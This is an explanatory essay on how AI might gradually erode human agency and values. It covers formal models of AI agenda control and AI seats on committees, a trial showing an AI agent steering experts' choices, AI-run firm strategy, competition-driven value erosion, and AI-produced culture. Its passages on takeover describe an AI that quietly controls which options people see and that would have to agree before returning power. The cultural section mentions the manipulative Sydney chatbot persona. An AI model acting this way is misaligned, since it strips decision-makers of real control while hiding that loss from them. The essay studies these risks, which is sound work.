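A community could keep its skills and knowledge but lose the power to use them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure that power with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

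One proposal is to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Human agency can fall because fewer people take part in decisions (disenfranchisement), because AI systems gain a say (AI enfranchisement), or because AI controls which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

In a hospital committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. This gives ten minimal coalitions, all made up entirely of humans. If two members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. There are then three minimal coalitions, still made up entirely of humans, but fewer people have a say.

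If AI systems take the two empty seats, there are again ten minimal coalitions of three:

| Members of the coalition | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|
| Three people | 1 |
| Two people and one AI | 6 |
| One person and two AIs | 3 |

The coalitions are the same size as at the start, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. The three people can still decide anything without the AI systems, but only if they all agree. The two AI systems need just one person to join them. If the AI systems always vote together, as two copies of one model might, and each person is equally likely to vote either way, the AI side wins seven votes out of eight.

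Now suppose the committee gives all five seats back to people and asks an AI only to organise the votes. The hospital can afford a new ward, more nurses or a scanner, and the members rank them as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Ward | Nurses | Scanner |
| Two people | Nurses | Scanner | Ward |
| One person | Scanner | Ward | Nurses |

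The ward beats the nurses by 3 votes to 2, the nurses beat the scanner by 4 to 1, and the scanner beats the ward by 3 to 2. If the AI puts the nurses against the scanner first, the nurses win and then lose to the ward. If it starts with the ward and the scanner, the committee ends up with the nurses, and if it starts with the ward and the nurses, the committee gets the scanner. As long as members vote for what they prefer, the AI can produce any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes, even though it has no vote itself.

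Preferences don't always form a cycle like this. When one option would beat every other, the order doesn't affect the result, but the AI can still leave that option off the list.

In each vote, all ten minimal winning coalitions are made up of humans, so someone counting seats would conclude that people are fully in control. To detect the problem, investigators would have to check whether any group of members could adopt an option the AI had left out. Letting any three members add options and set the order of votes would give them back that power.

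The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be an AI whose proposals always pass, a human dictator, or five people who must all agree on every decision. Whether humans have lost control therefore depends on who belongs to the coalition.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might not recover from an AI-controlled end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. These claims about institutions are plausible, but they don't follow from counting coalitions.

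Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A low rate of overruling would be hard to interpret, since people may accept advice because it is good or because they have stopped thinking about it. As of June 2026, RAND was still turning the model into audits that a government or company could use.

A randomised trial gives some idea of how much the second explanation could account for. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to expand or end a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

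The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But its preferences about the methods alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent thus had most of its influence before the specialists reached the main question, much as an agenda-setter does. More than half of the specialists considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

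The trial shows that people can hold all the formal power to decide while an AI determines much of the result. It doesn't test Moon and Boudreaux's model, and the specialists had little reason to resist because both methods were defensible.

### When every rival leaves strategy to AI

The theoretical study *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models delegation across a whole industry rather than in one committee. Each firm lets its own AI choose the firm's business model from a very large catalogue. The AI forecasts how each option would perform, picks one and learns from the result, but never observes what the rejected options would have earned.

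Suppose an AI expects one business model to earn 10 and another to earn 8. It chooses the first and earns 10, which confirms its forecast. The second would have earned 15, but the AI has no reason to try it. The study proves that firms in such an industry end up close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each AI is almost always right about the results it sees but may be badly wrong about those it doesn't see. The firms come to try new strategies only rarely, long before they have tried all the strategies in their catalogues.

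Managers can restart the search by adding a business model that the AI had not considered. The study assumes that people can do this because they know there are things they haven't thought of, and that AI can't. This assumption matters because an AI that could add business models to its own catalogue might not get stuck. The study acknowledges that firms run entirely by people can get stuck in the same way.

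The managers in this model still control the catalogue, but they may not want to use that power. If profits are already high, a new search risks losing them for an uncertain gain. In Critch's Production Web, boards give up control because they would lose business by keeping it, whereas the managers here need no pressure from rivals because leaving the AI alone is profitable enough. The study doesn't test this with data, and its authors know of no company that has handed its whole strategy to AI.

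## Whether competition erodes human values

Competition can make people lose things they care about even if they keep their skills and their power to decide. Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it track them everywhere. Careful drivers accept, which leaves the riskier ones in the untracked group, so the price of an untracked policy rises. More drivers then accept, and rival insurers start tracking so that they aren't left with only the riskiest drivers. Eventually few people can afford to drive untracked, even if most drivers would have preferred a market in which no insurer tracked anyone.

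Value erosion is the loss of something people care about because competition penalises those who spend resources on it. Dafoe (2020) reached the idea in *AI Governance* by generalising from AI races. If intense competition leads developers to trade safety for performance, it can also lead them to trade away anything else people value that slows them down. His examples are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies.

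In a 2022 handbook chapter also titled *AI Governance*, Dafoe adds that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had prepared to tell Congress that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones. His notes show how a company can use foreign competition to argue against regulation, but not whether the argument is correct.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term only for cases where competition permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. The insurance example would not qualify, because a single law could reverse it.

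### Erosion, moral change and mistakes

People also lose values in other ways. They may hear a good argument and change their minds, as many people in Britain did about slavery in the late eighteenth century. Or they may discover that they were wrong about what they valued. A town might campaign to save its bookshop and then find that hardly anyone misses it after it closes.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what people would do if keeping the value put nobody at a disadvantage. If drivers would choose privacy once every insurer had to stop tracking, competition explains the loss. If they would still choose to be tracked, they have changed their minds, never cared much about privacy, or prefer a cheaper policy. This test fails when competition has also changed what people want.

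### The argument for erosion

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how far erosion might go. He imagined minds that run on computers and compete for work. In one scenario, the minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nothing conscious remains. In another, they stay conscious but give up play, art, love and humour because these earn nothing. Bostrom suggested that people enjoy such things partly because they once helped to show off health or intelligence. Minds with easier ways to prove their abilities would have less use for such things.

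The argument that competition erodes human values depends on four premises: some things people value require resources, competitors who give up those things gain an advantage, that advantage makes their way of life spread, and nobody can stop this process alone.

The first premise is true of many things, but a competitor can care about something that takes resources without becoming weaker. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes the work people need done from the values that direct it and from the things they value. Parents who hire a security guard don't need their children to be good at fighting. In the same way, AI could do all the competitive work while people spent the proceeds on whatever they liked. A patient competitor could copy everything a ruthless rival did and differ only in what it finally bought. Carlsmith calls this idea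 the strategy-stealing assumption, a name he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail. He mainly worries about what he calls locust-like values, which favour growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust-like civilisation might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A rival that wanted to do something with the galaxy couldn't copy this without destroying what it was competing for. More ordinary values, such as a refusal to lie or a commitment to protect vulnerable people, can also be a handicap.

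Small differences in reinvestment matter only after enormous growth, as Critch's critics showed, but larger ones matter sooner. Suppose two communities each own half the world's wealth, which earns 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its return on gardens and music and so grows by 4%. The second community's share falls to 28% after a century and below 1% after five centuries. But after the first century it is 50 times richer than at the start and spends 50 times as much on gardens and music. It suffers a real loss only if the first community uses its greater wealth to buy up the land or set the rules.

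### Whether good traits also win

One objection to the second premise is that human values themselves came from competition. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight one another. Affection and kindness help people cooperate, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Millidge adds that when competition relaxes, creatures tend to drift at random instead of developing better values.

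Millidge also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few separate habitats, yet no single type has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which limits its success.

This explains where many values came from, but Millidge says they develop only under certain conditions. Competitors must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from cooperating, and remember well who has cheated. Their computing ability must also be limited. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would pay. An AI that could might cooperate almost all the time without having anything people would recognise as honesty.

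AI systems might not meet the other conditions either. One system could become much more powerful than the rest, or two could merge instead of learning to cooperate. If AI systems could read one another's programs, they might not need trust. Millidge thinks that might be a good outcome, even though some familiar values would disappear.

Carlsmith adds that people often aren't nice to the weak, which fits Hendrycks's warning that reciprocity may stop protecting people once they have little to offer.

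People in many countries have become richer and freer during two centuries of intense competition, which offers some comfort. Dafoe replies that industrial machines made human labour more valuable, and that this advantage would disappear if AI replaced that labour. Carlsmith adds that a century or so of success for liberal democracies is little evidence about all the political systems that might one day compete with them.

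Whether competition would eliminate consciousness, as in Bostrom's first scenario, is harder to judge. Carlsmith says any mind that can understand itself and the world might be conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without making minds less capable. Nobody knows whether all such minds would be conscious, and even if they were, competition could still produce minds that suffer.

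### Abundance

Assadi's historical example of the third premise is farming. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, almost everyone either became a farmer or was displaced by farmers. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi calls this reading of the evidence plausible rather than certain, but if it is right, farming spread across the world even though it did not make people's lives better.

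Modern societies seem to have more choice. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive. Wealth lets a country survive such decisions. Rapid technological change also preserves choice, because a practice that gives an advantage today may be obsolete before it displaces its rivals.

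Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom might not last. If the available resources can produce only so much wealth, population growth could eventually bring incomes back down to subsistence. And if technology stops changing, the most competitive practices will have time to take over.

The population argument looks weak for people, who have tended to have fewer children as they became richer. It is stronger for digital minds, which could copy themselves in minutes until they earned only enough to cover their running costs, as with the AI workers Davidson described. Abundance therefore protects values only if something limits how fast competitors multiply.

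### Who could stop it

In the insurance example, the government could ban tracking. For competition between countries, Assadi describes three things that could serve the same purpose: a world government, very strong agreements between powers, or weapons and defences that let each country safely ignore its rivals.

Suppose someone gives a world government a 40% chance, strong agreements a 50% chance if there is no world government, and secure defences a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance of getting none of the three is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance that it will do so is at least 15%. These figures are invented, and Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers. The calculation shows how confident someone has to be of getting at least one of the three before dismissing the danger. Assadi also leaves open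 whether a future that nobody chose would be bad.

Agreements work best when they would leave every competitor better off. Two countries in an arms race would both like to spend less on weapons, so both have a reason to sign a treaty. A locust-like system has no such reason, because a treaty would limit the growth it pursues. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require preventing such systems from arising or becoming powerful, and he finds this alarming. An authority strong enough to do that could also become a tyranny or stop all experimentation and growth. A reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locust-like systems completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, which would justify taking considerable but not unlimited risks to prevent them.

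### AI as a complement or a substitute

No experiment has tested this whole argument. The nearest formal evidence concerns skills. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn a craft, such as writing, by imitating the best practitioner they can find. Most learners fall short of that practitioner, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation learns from them. Progress therefore depends more on exceptional results than on average ones.

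Some people in the model use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result. Both uses reduce the average learning error, α, and the spread of results, β, but substitution reduces them more. For N learners who copy the same person, the formulas for their results, measured from that person's skill, are

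average result = −α + 0.58 × β

best result = −α + β × (0.58 + ln N)

In the paper's main comparison, the complement reduces error by 20% and spread by 5%, while the substitute reduces both by 50%. With 1,000 learners, and with α = 1 and β = 0.5 for people who don't use AI, the formulas give:

| | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Best result | +2.74 | +2.76 | +1.37 |

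A person in the model who switches from using AI as a complement to using it as a substitute immediately gains 0.17 on average. People tend to copy the AI habits of more skilled people, so substitution spreads. Zhong and colleagues find that substitution is the only strategy that survives when everyone can copy everyone else. But a population of substitute users improves only half as fast from one generation to the next, because its best learners are less exceptional.

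Zhong and colleagues simulated this 100 times for each kind of AI use, starting with 10% of the population using AI. At first the typical person was more skilled in the substitute population, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. The delay probably occurred because AI took time to spread, since people working without it kept producing exceptional results for others to copy. According to the formulas, if everyone had used AI from the beginning, the complement population would have overtaken the substitute population in the second generation.

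The complement population's advantage depends on the skill. If learners' results hardly differ even without AI, there is little variety to lose and accuracy matters more. In this example, substitution is better even in the long run when β is below about 0.09. Zhong and colleagues suggest advanced mathematics as a subject that is hard to learn and where beginners tend to make similar mistakes.

Variety is worth more in a larger population because there are more chances of producing an exceptional result. The text of the paper's supplement states that a larger population leaves more room for substitution, but the supplement's formula and the simulations both imply the opposite.

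### Selection between groups

Group boundaries can help the complement strategy prevail over substitution. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. People learned their craft within their own group but could copy AI habits from outsiders. In one simulation, which reserved 85% of encounters for members of the same group, complement use eventually became dominant across the groups, whereas substitution took over when there were no groups.

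The complement group gradually becomes more skilled than the others, so outsiders who meet its members copy the way they use AI. Too much contact between groups prevents this spread, because a substitute user inside the complement group can imitate its best people without adding to the variety that produced them, and so does better than everyone around them. In a further set of 100 runs, complement use spread only when more than about 90% of encounters were within groups.

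That higher figure is the better guide. The settings printed for the 85% example probably contain a misprint, because they give both uses the same reduction in error, which would leave substitution with no advantage for the individual.

The model measures skill and cultural variety, not values. The people in it care only about skill. A real population could lose variety in its writing while its members kept all their moral beliefs. The model is relevant to value erosion because it includes something that benefits the group but that no individual gains by supplying. Honesty in public life might be similar, but that would need separate evidence.

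Zhong and colleagues also concede that the older model of culture they build on has little direct empirical support. They add that AI might speed up learning so much that skills reach a very high level before progress stalls.

They recommend keeping boundaries between organisations and training specialised AI models on different data. That would be difficult if people everywhere consulted the same few models, because even groups that never met would be learning from the same source.

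### Culture when AI produces much of it

Selection between groups also matters in Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture. They treat ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that spread when people adopt them and pass them on. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and methods of settling disputes do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the community holding it usually disappeared with that community, which limited the damage.

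The Shakers, a Christian group in the United States, illustrate this limit. They required celibacy, so they could replace members only by recruiting or adopting, and they shrank from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful today. If AI systems had written Shaker sermons and discussed them with one another, the creed could have kept spreading without any Shakers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to come to both produce and consume culture. Ideas that AI systems can easily understand and repeat would then gain an advantage, whether or not they helped people. Competition among ideas would also speed up. A program could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in the time it now takes people to notice one spreading, leaving societies less time to develop resistance.

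Their example of a pattern that spreads through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could make another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and developers now usually train their products not to behave this way. People also created most of the publicity, so the example shows that machines can preserve a cultural pattern, but it doesn't show that such a pattern can thrive without human interest.

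People could lose influence over culture even while their own part of it flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. In a worse case, AI would produce a culture that people could no longer follow, or one in which they served as recruits in disputes they didn't understand.

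The need for a society to survive has never limited harmful ideas very much. Communities have kept slavery and religious persecution for centuries without collapsing, and Kulveit and colleagues call this safeguard imperfect. Losing it would matter most for ideas so destructive that no human society could have survived them.

### When people prefer the new values

Suppose the tracked drivers' grandchildren refuse an untracked policy at the same price because they find the old wish for privacy strange. The earlier test would then show no erosion, even though competition started the change in attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty, noting that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have made little sense in many earlier societies.

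One way to judge whether values have eroded is to use the standards of the people who lived before the change. Assadi defines an unchosen future similarly, by comparing it with what the dominant actors would have chosen before competition took over. This comparison shows whether anyone chose the result, but using it to judge whether the result is good gives earlier generations too much authority. Many people in 1700, for example, would have regarded the abolition of slavery as a loss.

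Another answer depends on how the new preference came about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The grandchildren may have stopped wanting privacy because they couldn't have it. If so, their contentment is poor evidence that privacy was worthless, since they would have adapted either way. But their having adapted isn't evidence that they are wrong, because people also adapt sensibly to things they can't change.

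The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities that every person needs for a decent life, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, instead of relying on people's preferences. By this standard, a society that lost one of these capabilities would be worse off even if nobody complained. The standard is clear, but it only settles the question for people who accept her list.

Others ask what people would want if they knew more. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were those who had experienced both, and Peter Railton defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. The grandchildren could at least try a year without tracking. If most of them then wanted to keep their privacy, that would be good evidence of a loss. If they didn't, we still wouldn't know whether they had judged privacy fairly or had grown up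 unable to appreciate it.

The origin of people's values can't settle whether competition has eroded them. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, including their love for their children. If a history of competition were enough to discredit the grandchildren's values, it would discredit their grandparents' too. Street concluded that value depends on the valuer's attitudes. On that view, the change in values between the two generations is a loss by the grandparents' standards but may not be one by the grandchildren's.

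This difficulty does not arise in Bostrom's world without consciousness, because nobody there could prefer the new arrangement. On most theories of value, nothing there could be good or bad for anyone. It is harder to judge a world in which people survive, feel satisfied and want less than their ancestors did.

A society that could prevent its values from eroding might also prevent moral progress, which makes policy difficult as well. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could store a civilisation's values indefinitely and enforce its rules, and that people could reset any system whose goals began to drift. If such systems had existed in 1700, they could have protected slavery from its critics.
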